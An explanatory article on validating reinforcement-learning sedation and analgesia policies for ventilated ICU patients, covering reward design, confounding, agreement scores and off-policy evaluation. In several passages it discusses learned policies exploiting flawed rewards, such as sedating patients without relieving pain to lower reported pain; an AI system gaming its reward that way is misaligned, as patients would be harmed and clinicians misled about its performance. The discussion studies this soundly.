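# Validating learned treatment policies that depart from clinicians in rare, complex cases

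## What a learned dosing policy is and what it means to deviate

A learned dosing policy is a rule, computed from past patients' records, that turns the information available about a patient into a dose. The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by aiming for a high total score. Researchers have built such policies for fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, for weaning patients off ventilators and for sedation. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed a decade of this work and found 21 studies, 16 of them about how much of a drug to give.

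A learned dosing policy can match clinicians closely on average and still recommend something quite different for a small number of patients, often those with many illnesses at once. Validating the policy means finding out whether those departures would help or harm patients, which is much harder than measuring how often the policy and clinicians agree.

### The sedation task

Most patients on a mechanical ventilator need both pain relief and sedation. Clinicians in the intensive care unit (ICU) use four main types of drug. Opioids such as fentanyl and morphine relieve pain. Propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic, acts and wears off quickly, but it does not relieve pain, and it lowers blood pressure by widening the blood vessels. Benzodiazepines such as midazolam are older sedatives that guidelines now rank behind the alternatives. Dexmedetomidine leaves patients rousable and preserves their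 drive to breathe, though it can slow the heart and lower blood pressure.

Staff adjust these drugs using bedside scales. The Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS) runs from −5, unresponsive, to +4, combative. The Riker Sedation-Agitation Scale (SAS) runs from 1, unarousable, through 4, calm and cooperative, to 7, dangerously agitated. All three guidelines reviewed in *Comparison of clinical practice guidelines for the management of pain* rate these two scales as the most valid and reliable. Pain is harder to measure. Patients who can communicate may rate their own pain, and nurses infer it for the rest from behaviour such as limb movement or fighting the ventilator.

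Patients given too little sedation breathe against the ventilator, pull out their own tubes and suffer physiological stress. Too much sedation prolongs ventilation and the ICU stay, and contributes to delirium, lasting cognitive impairment and death, according to Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *Dexmedetomidine vs. propofol for sedation in mechanically ventilated ICU patients*.

Between those extremes, clinicians have not settled on one approach. The American critical-care guideline update, *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guideline* (Lewis, Balas and Stollings, 2025), suggests dexmedetomidine over propofol where light sedation or less delirium matters most. *Dexmedetomidine- or Clonidine-Based Sedation Compared With Propofol in Critically Ill Patients* (Walsh, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial of 1,437 adults in 41 British ICUs. Dexmedetomidine did not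 get patients off the ventilator significantly sooner than propofol, delirium rates were similar, and agitation was about 54% more frequent with dexmedetomidine. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found less delirium with dexmedetomidine, but its 15 main trials all date from 2021 or earlier, and the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The "usual care" that a learned policy departs from is therefore a range of practices.

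### One hourly decision

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure and failing kidneys is on a ventilator for pneumonia. At 2 p.m. she is restless (SAS 5) and grimacing, and her mean arterial pressure is 66 mmHg, just above the usual floor of 65. Her nurse could raise the propofol, which will probably calm her but may lower her blood pressure. If pain is the cause, more fentanyl would be the better choice. The nurse could also use dexmedetomidine or wait an hour.

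In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, her condition at 2 p.m. is the *state* and the doses for the next hour are the *action*. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, represent the action as four numbers, one for each drug group. By 3 p.m. she is in a new state, partly because of those doses, and a formula assigns the hour a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the doses. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards over the stay,

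r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. Romero-Hernández and Camara used 0.99, so a reward 24 hours away keeps about 79% of its weight. An earlier sedation policy, by Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 0.001. At that setting anything beyond the next reading hardly matters.

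The people who write a reward can get it wrong. Eghbali and colleagues wanted to keep SAS between 3 and 4 and mean arterial pressure between 65 and 85 mmHg with as little drug as possible. Their formula scores each hour on those goals if the patient has moved closer to the target ranges, and otherwise gives zero, which they intended as a penalty. As printed, the formula can score a deterioration above an improvement. A patient in the right SAS range whose pressure rises from 50 to 58 earns a negative score, because 58 is still too low, while one whose pressure falls from 58 to 50 earns zero. A policy that maximised this reward would have some reason to prefer the deterioration. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, makes the general point that a policy can exploit what its reward leaves out and still be mathematically optimal.

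*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a program on hourly records of what staff measured, what they gave and what followed. Nobody can let a program learn sedation by trial and error, as it could learn the board game Go. The *behaviour policy* is the pattern of clinicians' choices in those records, expressed as probabilities. The records show what tended to happen after doses that clinicians often gave to a certain kind of patient, but the program has to extrapolate for doses they almost never gave.

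The program's input, called a "state", also describes the patient only partially. The woman's true condition includes how well her heart is pumping and how fast her kidneys are clearing the drugs, and the program receives only indirect evidence of either. Romero-Hernández and Camara gave their program 22 values an hour, including vital signs, laboratory results and bedside scores, but no diagnoses. Such a policy could account for her heart failure only through its effects on those values. Zhao notes that a record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it, and that a missing test may reflect how worried the staff were. Researchers therefore treat the true state as hidden and let the policy use the whole history of measurements and doses, usually compressed into a short list of numbers.

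The learned policy can depend heavily on how the patient data are compressed. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from the clusters. When they repeated this with the same data and algorithm, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. A policy this unstable will often disagree with clinicians, and much of that disagreement will have no medical basis.

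### What a deviation can mean

A *deviation* is a difference between the policy's recommendation and the clinician's choice that is large enough to matter clinically. How large that is depends on the drug and the patient. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that adjust the drug in steps of 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour. In patients who developed delirium, clinicians gave 0.236 on average and the learned policy recommended 0.117, a gap of about one step. In patients who did not, the gap was 0.063, less than one step. For propofol, a small increase that is trivial at a mean arterial pressure of 90 mmHg could be dangerous at 66.

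Suppose that at 2 p.m. the policy recommends less opioid and more propofol than the woman's nurse gives her. The recommendation may be better than usual care, because the policy has learned a pattern across thousands of stays that no single clinician could see. She may do about as well either way. Or the recommendation may be worse, because the reward was wrong, the policy lacked a fact the nurse had, or the records contained too few patients like her.

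Two treatments can be called equivalent only with respect to a particular outcome. In the British trial, Walsh and colleagues found similar mortality over 180 days with dexmedetomidine and propofol, but severe slowing of the heart was 62% more frequent with dexmedetomidine. A policy that replaced propofol with dexmedetomidine might be equivalent on survival but worse for a patient whose heart already runs slow. A trial that finds no difference on average also does not establish that there is none for that patient.

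Some research presumes that one side is right when a learned policy and a clinician disagree. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes earlier sepsis work as treating the policy as the teacher and clinicians' departures from it as errors. It proposes the reverse, using clinicians' overrides to correct the system. Either presumption can be a sensible basis for a design, but both are weak evidence about who is right for a particular patient.

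Higher mortality among patients whose clinicians departed from the policy does not show that the policy's doses would have been better. Suppose that, among 1,000 past patients, the policy and the clinicians agreed on 900 stable ones, of whom 45 (5%) died, and disagreed on 100 frail ones, of whom 30 (30%) died. Mortality is six times as high where they disagreed, but none of those 100 patients received the doses the policy recommended. The figures would be the same whether those doses would have saved ten of the thirty who died, changed nothing, or killed ten more patients.

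In real records, some frail patients did get doses close to the policy's, and researchers can compare them with the others. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of a learned policy for tube feeding in intensive care, found that mortality was lowest where clinicians' choices were close to the policy's and rose as they diverged. The association remained after statistical adjustment, and deviation from a random policy showed no such association. This is decent evidence that the policy had learned something related to outcome. But a policy that diverged from clinicians mainly in the sickest patients would produce much the same pattern if the adjustment missed part of the severity of their illness. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) runs a similar regression and treats the result only as an association, which suggests that a policy is in line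 with good care but doesn't prove that it is the best one.

The underlying problem is *confounding*, in which something that influences both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look responsible for the outcome. For example, Balzer, Weiß and colleagues (2015), in *Early deep sedation is associated with decreased in-hospital and two-year follow-up survival*, compared patients with a RASS of −3 or below in their first 48 hours with more lightly sedated ones. Deep sedation may well have shortened lives, but doctors also order it for some of the patients most likely to die. Another cohort study, *Early sedation and clinical outcomes of mechanically ventilated patients*, found a similar link with hospital mortality and called for randomised trials. More data of the same kind would not settle whether deep sedation shortens lives. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical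 check can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

Individual cases do not settle the question either. Lee and colleagues show four patients, one for each combination of dose agreement (the recommended and given doses were close or divergent) and outcome (delirium or no delirium). They suggest that a slightly lower dose might have been enough for the patient with divergent doses and no delirium. They may be right, but the case cannot confirm it because the patient received the higher dose.

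### Why the rarest patients matter most

Patient records give the strongest evidence about dosing when many similar patients received different doses for reasons unrelated to their prognosis, such as differences in habit between hospital units. A *rare high-complexity case* is a patient whose combination of illnesses, drugs or physiology is uncommon in the records. The records therefore contain almost no such comparisons for these patients. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and most patients fall into a few of them.

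Scarce data widens the margin of error and can also push a policy towards the untried option. Gottesman and colleagues found that their sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were almost no examples of how badly these patients do without treatment, so minimal treatment appeared better than aggressive treatment.

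These patients also take more drugs, and the drugs interact. Lee and colleagues found that patients on both dexmedetomidine and propofol needed more dexmedetomidine than those on dexmedetomidine alone. They offer several explanations, which imply different doses for the next patient. For example, the patients on both drugs may have been sicker or harder to sedate, or one drug may have changed how the body handled the other.

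Clinical consensus is also limited here, so it provides a weak check. Liu and colleagues report that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care are based on randomised trials, and many ICU patients are too ill to enter one. Walsh and colleagues' trial excluded people with acute brain injury and those not expected to survive another day. Policy developers also leave out such patients. Eghbali and colleagues excluded patients with severe respiratory failure or severe brain injury because their sedation is idiosyncratic, and everyone in the final data set survived. The patients who are hardest to treat can therefore be missing from both the trials and the training data.

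They also have the least reserve. A healthy heart can compensate for an hour of slightly too much propofol, but the woman with heart failure and a mean pressure of 66 may not be able to, and her failing kidneys need that pressure.

These concerns don't justify forbidding deviations in complex patients. Standard protocols often ignore combinations of illness, and Liu and colleagues argue that critically ill patients may benefit from treatment that departs from them. If clinicians can gain anything from a learned policy, it may well be in treating these patients. In the sedation study by Romero-Hernández and Camara, two policies trained on different rewards diverged as patients' comorbidity rose.

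### Advice, automatic control and the safety case

The danger of a wrong recommendation depends partly on whether a clinician reviews it before the dose changes. In *decision support*, the system displays a dose and a clinician accepts, changes or ignores it. In a *closed loop*, the system adjusts the infusion pump without anyone approving each change. If the policy is wrong about the woman at 2 p.m., her nurse can refuse the recommendation under decision support, but a closed loop raises the propofol and may raise it again if she is still restless at 3 p.m.

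Zhao argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require stronger evidence, so closed-loop dosing would need much stronger evidence than advice. Romero-Hernández and Camara want systems like theirs used only for decision support. But clinicians may defer to the advice when they should not, or stop reading it, so the treatment patients receive comes from a joint policy of human and machine. No retrospective study has measured that joint policy.

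Developers and hospitals can explain why they trust such a system in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for hourly advice to nurses in one hospital's ICU would not cover a closed loop in the same unit, or the same advice in a hospital with different patients and staffing.

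## A sedation policy that departs from clinicians in the most complex patients

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two sedation policies on the same records with the same algorithm, but one was rewarded for reducing pain alone and the other for reducing both pain and deaths. Both dosed much as clinicians did in most patients. They differed in patients with many other illnesses, where the pain-only policy favoured opioids and the other used more propofol. Patients died more often when their clinicians dosed like the pain-only policy and less often when their clinicians dosed like the other policy.

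The study cannot show that the policy trained on survival found a safer way to sedate complex patients, but it is a good case for working out what a policy's departures from clinicians mean and how to measure them.

### Earlier sedation policies

The earlier sedation policies that Romero-Hernández and Camara review used rewards based on data that staff chart during the ICU stay, such as vital signs and sedation scores. None of these rewards included survival.

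Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, combined sedation with the decision to take a patient off the ventilator. They left out patients who died, reasoning that most of those deaths had causes beyond the scope of weaning. That may be true, but a program trained only on survivors has no record of a fatal dose to learn from. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, kept the same reward structure and exclusion. They inferred the reward weights from clinicians' recorded choices and found that clinicians cared more about stable heart and breathing rates than about oxygenation. Their method assumes that the recorded choices were close to the best available, so it gives no independent reason to depart from them.

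*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues, 2019) added pain to the reward, giving equal weight to low pain, a heart rate of 60 to 100 and a breathing rate of 12 to 20. The breathing term hardly falls any further once the rate is a few breaths below 12. As a result, a pain-free patient with a heart rate of 80 who breathes only four times a minute, a sign of serious opioid overdose, scores 0.33 for that hour. A patient with the same heart rate who breathes normally, 16 times a minute, but is in the worst possible pain scores 0.31. The paper presents the work as an illustration, so the formula should not be judged as a product, but it shows that a reward that looks balanced can make a bad trade-off at the extremes.

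In 2021, Eghbali and colleagues based their policy's reward on sedation and blood pressure. *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Sedation and Delirium Management*, a follow-up by Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, added delirium to the reward.

| Study | What the policy chose | What the reward counted | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Ventilator on or off, four levels of sedation | Vital signs, time on the ventilator, failed weaning | 2,464 successfully discharged patients |
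| Yu and colleagues | Ventilator on or off, four levels of propofol | The same, with weights inferred from clinicians | 707 cases |
| Lopez-Martinez and colleagues | 14 levels of morphine | Pain, heart rate, breathing rate | 6,843 admissions |
| Eghbali and colleagues, 2021 | Any dose of propofol and fentanyl | Sedation, blood pressure, amount of drug | 1,757 patients |
| Eghbali and colleagues, follow-up | Raise, lower or hold propofol, midazolam and fentanyl | Sedation, blood pressure, delirium | 1,346 patients |
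| Romero-Hernández and Camara | Any dose of four drug groups | Pain, with or without death | 47,144 stays |

### One set of records, two rewards

Romero-Hernández and Camara used records of 47,144 ICU stays by 30,087 adults from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one academic hospital in Massachusetts. They converted eight drugs into four hourly doses: opioids as the equivalent amount of oral morphine, benzodiazepines as the equivalent amount of midazolam, and propofol and dexmedetomidine per kilogram of body weight.

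The researchers deleted drug doses above the 99th percentile to remove implausible values. Some of those were probably charting errors. But a patient who is severely agitated or has used opioids for years may need a very high dose, so the deletion may also have removed real doses given to unusual patients.

The reward for each hour *t* of a stay lasting *T* hours has a pain term and a death term:

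rₜ = −w_pain × (1/T) × (painₜ / pain_max) − w_death × m, with the death term applied only in the last hour

Here *m* is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. Policy A gave death a weight of zero, and Policy B gave death ten times the weight it gave pain.

Because the formula divides pain by the length of the stay, the worst possible pain in every hour adds up to a penalty of 1, compared with 10 for a death. Under this formula, policy B should leave a patient in constant maximal pain whenever doing so cuts the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. Many patients and doctors would agree with that trade-off, but some would not, particularly near the end of life.

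Training discounted later rewards by 1% an hour, so the ratio favours survival less in long stays. Valued at admission, a death at the end of a ten-day stay counts for only about 0.9 units, against 0.4 for constant maximal pain, which lowers the ratio from 10 to about 2.4. Patients with many illnesses often stay longest, so early in their stay the reward meant to protect them gives their survival less weight than the ratio of 10 suggests.

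Both rewards also depend on reported pain. A heavily sedated patient reports little of it, so a policy could earn reward by sedating patients without relieving their pain. Romero-Hernández and Camara list such reward exploitation among the open questions.

They trained the policies on 64% of the stays, used 16% to choose settings and kept 20%, about 9,400 stays, for testing. No patient had stays in more than one of these groups. For each test stay they calculated an *agreement score*:

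C = 1 − (1/4T) × Σ |clinician's dose − policy's dose| / largest recorded dose of that drug

The sum runs over the four drug groups and every hour of the stay. A score of 1 means identical doses throughout.

Suppose that at 2 p.m. the nurse caring for the woman with heart failure gives more opioid and less propofol than the policy recommends. The opioid difference is 10% of the largest recorded dose, and the propofol difference is 20% of the largest recorded dose. Neither the nurse nor the policy uses the other two drug groups. The score for that hour is 1 − (0.10 + 0.20)/4, or 0.925.

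### What the two policies did

Both policies agreed closely with clinicians on average. Romero-Hernández and Camara attribute this mainly to a training penalty for departing from clinicians' doses, so high agreement in typical patients was nearly guaranteed.

They then compared agreement with outcomes using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two quantities are unrelated. The correlation between agreement and mortality was −0.316 for policy B and +0.119 for policy A, so patients whose treatment resembled policy A's recommendations were somewhat more likely to die. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less cumulative pain, more strongly for policy B.

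Both mortality correlations had p-values below 0.0001, but with about 9,400 stays, a correlation of only 0.04 would reach that level. The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large or important the effect is. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the effects modest and the findings preliminary.

The policies differed most in the small share of patients with high scores on the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses from recorded diagnoses. As the index rose, policy A reinforced the dosing patterns typical of patients with more illnesses and favoured opioids more strongly. Policy B moved away from those patterns, limiting opioids and relying mainly on increased continuous propofol.

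Romero-Hernández and Camara illustrate this with a test patient whose index was 21. Policy B recommended considerably less opioid for this patient than the clinician gave or policy A recommended. The chart cannot show whether policy B would have spared the patient an overdose or left the patient in pain.

A hospital that chose the policy that departed less from clinicians in complex patients would apparently end up with policy A, which was trained without regard to survival. Closeness to usual care gives some protection against bizarre doses, but it is a poor way to choose between these two policies.

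### How an average hides a subgroup

Suppose a policy has an agreement score of 0.97 in 95% of patients and 0.60 in the other 5%. A score of 0.60 means that the policy and the clinician differ by 40% of the largest recorded dose, averaged over every drug and hour. But the average score across all patients is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.95, so someone who saw only that average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

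A dangerous disagreement can leave the score well above 0.60. If the woman's nurse and the policy differ as they did at 2 p.m. for six hours and match exactly for the other 18, her score for the day is 0.98, yet six hours of extra propofol could seriously harm her at a mean arterial pressure of 66. The formula averages the difference over the drugs she isn't receiving and the hours when the nurse and the policy agreed. It also ignores direction, so her score would be the same if the policy had recommended less propofol than the nurse gave.

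Agreement with doctors is also hard to interpret for drugs that patients receive only occasionally. In the records that Lopez-Martinez and colleagues used, doctors gave morphine in 5.8% of hours, so a policy that never gave it would match them 94.2% of the time. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues instead report that their policy recommended morphine in 99% of the hours when doctors gave it. But a policy that recommended morphine every hour would score 100% on that measure, and theirs did recommend it more continuously than doctors gave it.

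A policy's agreement with clinicians means little without the same figure for trivial policies, such as never treating or always treating. Repeating the previous hour's dose is a tougher comparison, because staff often leave an infusion unchanged for hours. A learned policy that agrees with clinicians no better than this rule may have learned very little about when to change a dose, which is the decision that matters.

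### Better measures of deviation

The simplest improvement is to report the *signed* deviation for each drug (the policy's dose minus the clinician's) in the units that clinicians use. Giving 20 mg too much morphine and giving 20 mg too little are different hazards, but their signed deviations average to zero. A report should therefore give the frequency and size of overdosing and underdosing separately, as well as the mean.

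Romero-Hernández and Camara calculated signed deviations for opioids and propofol, correlated them with the comorbidity index, and found that the two policies respond to complexity in opposite ways. But a correlation doesn't show how large the deviation is, or whether the policy recommends more or less than the clinician. If a policy gave 10 mg less opioid than clinicians to patients with few illnesses and 2 mg less to patients with many, its signed deviation would rise with comorbidity although it always recommended less. The average signed deviation at each level of comorbidity would show both size and direction.

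Dividing patients into bands by complexity would give those averages and the number of patients behind each. These counts matter because the top band will be small. If it holds 50 patients and none has a dangerous deviation, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

A comorbidity index is also an imperfect guide to how rare a case is. Two patients with an index of 21 may have no diagnoses in common, and one of them may have a combination that the unit treats every week. The index is based on diagnoses and leaves out how ill the patient currently is. It makes sense to add bands for particular combinations, such as heart failure with kidney failure, and for the patient's current condition, such as low blood pressure or the use of drugs to raise it.

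Researchers should also examine the largest deviations. The worst 1% of the 9,400 test stays is 94, few enough to review one by one. Sedatives accumulate, particularly when the kidneys or liver are failing, so a moderate excess that lasts ten hours can be worse than a large one that lasts an hour. Ranking stays by their worst run of hours as well as by their worst single hour would help catch both.

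All of these measures need a threshold for how large a difference matters clinically. The agreement score measures differences against the largest recorded dose, which depends on the most extreme patient in the records and is unrelated to harm. Clinicians could instead set limits for each drug and condition, for example by counting every hour in which the policy recommends materially more propofol than the clinician gave while mean arterial pressure is below 70. They should set these limits before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them could easily choose a threshold that makes a favoured policy look safe.

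We could describe the deviations perfectly and still not know whether they help patients. Like several groups before them, Romero-Hernández and Camara tried to find out by examining how agreement between the policy and clinicians related to patient outcomes.

### Why agreement with survivors' treatment proves little

Sepsis researchers used this kind of evidence early on. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) plotted mortality against the difference between the dose the learned policy recommended and the dose the patient received. Mortality was generally lowest where the difference was zero, which the paper took as a sign that the policy was valid. Such plots are often U-shaped, with mortality rising on both sides of zero.

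Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a sepsis policy of their own, a policy that chose treatments at random, and a policy that never treated anyone. All three produced U-shaped curves. For vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the three curves were indistinguishable.

A no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between its dose and the doctor's is the dose the doctor gave. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, and this explains the no-treatment curve. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives the same explanation.

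The other two curves resembled it because of how Gottesman and colleagues had grouped the doses. They used one group for no treatment and four groups with equal numbers of the remaining doses. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical dose in every group but the highest was close to zero on the scale of the plot. A policy could recommend almost any dose below the top group and look like a policy of no treatment. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to avoid such plots and to rely on expert clinicians and the medical literature where statistical evaluation is too difficult.

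Claims like these can also become stronger as others repeat them. The abstract of Eghbali and colleagues' follow-up study reports that physicians who agreed with the policy were 29% more likely to keep sedation in the target range. The results section gives no separate figures for physicians who agreed and disagreed. It compares the time patients spent outside the range under clinicians, about 30%, with 0.45% under the learned policy, although no patient had received the policy's doses. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey, then credits the policy with optimal sedation in 99.5% of ICU *stays*, whereas Eghbali and colleagues had reported 99.5% of the *time*.

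The result for policies A and B is harder to dismiss than the sepsis plots, in which Gottesman and colleagues found that good and absurd policies looked alike. Romero-Hernández and Camara found opposite correlations for A and B even though both were trained on the same records, so something about the policies' doses must explain the difference.

But opposite correlations can arise even if treatment has no effect. Suppose frail patients receive opioids at 40% of the maximum dose and other patients at 10%, and frail patients die more often, but opioids don't affect survival. A policy that never gives opioids has an opioid agreement of 0.60 with the frail patients' treatment and 0.90 with the others', so agreement correlates with survival. A policy that gives everyone 50% of the maximum has agreements of 0.90 and 0.60, so agreement correlates with death. Neither policy uses any information about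 the patient. Running a few such policies through the same analysis would show how much of the −0.316 needs another explanation.

Propofol deserves particular suspicion, because Romero-Hernández and Camara found that it was the main source of policy B's association with lower mortality. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so clinicians tend to hold it back when pressure is already low, and patients with low pressure are more likely to die. If policy B recommends steady propofol, clinicians will agree with it most often in patients stable enough to tolerate the drug. Those patients would tend to survive on any sedative, so the association could reflect *confounding by indication*.

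If this explanation is right, policy B's propofol doses would be most dangerous in the patients whose clinicians departed from them, such as the woman with a pressure of 66. But the policy receives blood pressure as an input, so it may have learned to hold back propofol as clinicians do. Its signed propofol deviations during hours of low blood pressure would show whether it had.

A similar problem may affect opioids. When doctors stop life support, they often give large doses of opioids to keep the patient comfortable. If the records include such patients, agreement with an opioid-heavy policy would correlate with low pain and high mortality, as it does for policy A. Policy B's reward would train it to avoid those doses because they often preceded death, even if the opioids caused none of the deaths.

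Differences in comorbidity probably do not explain the whole association between agreement with policy B and death. If comorbidity were the only link, the correlation between agreement and death would be roughly the correlation of agreement with comorbidity multiplied by the correlation of comorbidity with death. To produce −0.316, these might have to be, for example, −0.6 and +0.53, which seems strong for an index of recorded diagnoses. Some of the remainder could come from how acutely ill the patients were, and some from a real benefit of policy B's doses, which the study does not rule out.

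Romero-Hernández and Camara cite earlier studies in which regimens balancing opioids with propofol did better than opioid-dominant sedation. These results make policy B's approach more plausible, but the benefits were in length of stay and time on the ventilator, not survival. One study compared remifentanil and propofol with midazolam and fentanyl. Patients in the propofol group also avoided a benzodiazepine and received a much shorter-acting opioid, and either change could have helped them. The study doesn't test policy B's recommendation to hold back the opioid and rely on propofol in patients with many illnesses.

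## Estimating from past records how the policy would have performed

Correlations between agreement and outcome compare patients whose clinicians dosed like the policy with patients whose clinicians did not. Researchers would rather know how the same patients would have fared if the policy had chosen every dose. *Off-policy evaluation* is the attempt to estimate this from records of care that clinicians chose. It estimates the policy's *value*, which Gottesman and colleagues define as the average total reward patients would accumulate under it.

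Most studies use importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling reuses the real outcomes of patients who were treated much as the policy would have treated them. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model to predict outcomes under the policy's doses. Both can work for common cases, but in rare ones importance sampling has almost no data to use, and there is little data to check fitted Q-evaluation's predictions against.

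### Importance sampling

Suppose 100 similar patients each needed a single decision about propofol. Clinicians gave 80 of them a low dose, and 8 died. They gave the other 20 a high dose, and 4 died. Only those 20 patients provide evidence about a policy that would give everyone the high dose, so each is weighted as five patients and the other 80 get zero weight. The estimated mortality under the policy is 20%.

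If a policy chose the high dose half the time, its estimated mortality would use records from both dose groups. Each patient's weight is the policy's probability of giving the dose the patient received, divided by the clinicians' probability of giving it. The weight is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for the high dose and 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, for the low dose. With 4 deaths in the high-dose group and 8 in the low-dose group among 100 patients, the estimated mortality is (4 × 2.5 + 8 × 0.625)/100, or 15%.

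For a stay with many decisions, the weight is the product of these ratios over every hour:

w = [π(dose₁)/μ(dose₁)] × [π(dose₂)/μ(dose₂)] × … × [π(dose_T)/μ(dose_T)]

Here π is the learned policy's probability of giving the recorded dose, given the patient's history up to that hour, and μ is the behaviour policy's probability of giving it. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each stay's total reward by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of stays. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead. The ordinary estimate is correct on average if μ is correct, but one very large weight can push it outside the range of possible total rewards. The weighted estimate stays within the range of total rewards in the records, but has some bias in small samples. If one stay holds nearly all the weight, the weighted estimate will be close to that stay's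 total reward.

The *effective sample size* measures how far the weights have concentrated on a few patients:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is 100²/(20 × 5²), or 20, for the policy that always gives the high dose, and 64 for the policy that gives it half the time. A low figure is a reliable warning, but a high one is only mildly reassuring, because the formula measures only how uneven the weights are. If clinicians never gave anyone the recommended treatment, every weight could be equally tiny and the effective sample size could still be high. The average weight is a useful second check, since it should be close to 1.

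Learned policies usually recommend a single dose, which makes π equal to 1 for that dose and 0 for every other. One hour of disagreement then gives the entire stay a weight of zero. If the policy and the clinician agree in 90% of hours, independently each hour, the chance that they agree throughout a 24-hour stay is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. With 50% agreement, it is about 6 in 100 million. In practice, hours of agreement cluster together, so more stays will match than this calculation implies, but these will tend to be uneventful stays with no difficult decisions.

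A hypothetical dataset contains 200 complex stays of 24 hours each, of which 60 (30%) ended in death. If clinicians have a 90% chance of giving the policy's recommended dose each hour, about 16 stays will match the policy throughout. If 4 of those 16 patients died, the estimated mortality is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 52%, so the policy could be much better or much worse than the clinicians. The interval also treats the 16 stays as equally weighted, which they won't be. If the probability of the recommended dose was 9% rather than 90% in just one hour of one stay, that stay has ten times the weight of each of the others, and the effective sample size falls from 16 to 5.4. At 50% agreement, the chance that any of the 200 stays matches is about 1 in 84,000.

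The effective sample size can be small even without long stays. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, with only two decision points per patient and six options at each. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the sample, and Rhee dropped importance sampling as the main method.

Importance sampling depends on three conditions. For each kind of patient, clinicians must sometimes have given the dose the policy recommends, a condition called support. The records must contain everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. And the estimated behaviour policy must be accurate, because its errors multiply too. If the estimated probability of the recorded dose is 5% too low in every hour, the weight of a 24-hour stay is about 3.4 times too large.

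### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these products by learning a function, Q(state, dose), that predicts a patient's total future reward if staff give this dose now and follow the policy afterwards.

1. Collect every recorded hour as a state, the dose given, the reward and the next state.
2. Start with a Q that predicts zero for everyone.
3. For each hour, calculate a target: the recorded reward plus γ times Q's prediction for the next state, *with the dose the policy would choose there*.
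4. Retrain Q to predict these targets from the state and the dose actually given.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle, then average Q over the first hour of all stays, using the policy's first dose.

After the first pass, Q estimates the next hour's reward. After the second, it estimates the reward over the next two hours, and each further pass adds another hour. For example, suppose the woman with heart failure has a recorded reward of −0.02 for the hour starting at 2 p.m., and Q currently predicts −1.50 for her 3 p.m. state under the dose the policy would give then. With γ at 0.99, the target for 2 p.m. is −0.02 + 0.99 × (−1.50), or about −1.51.

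This procedure doesn't require anyone to have followed the policy for 24 hours. It uses every recorded hour, so it can give a stable estimate where importance sampling has almost no usable data left. Rhee cites work by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies nearly in their true order, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The weak point is the 3 p.m. prediction. If no patient with a failing heart and a mean pressure of 66 received the dose the policy would choose, Q's prediction has to be extrapolated from different patients, perhaps people with healthy hearts who tolerated the propofol well. That prediction is then used as if it were data in the 2 p.m. target, which in turn affects the 1 p.m. target. The method therefore assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the patient's future, that the model can represent the true pattern of outcomes, and that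 the records cover the states and doses the policy would lead to. Like importance sampling, it also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both dose and outcome.

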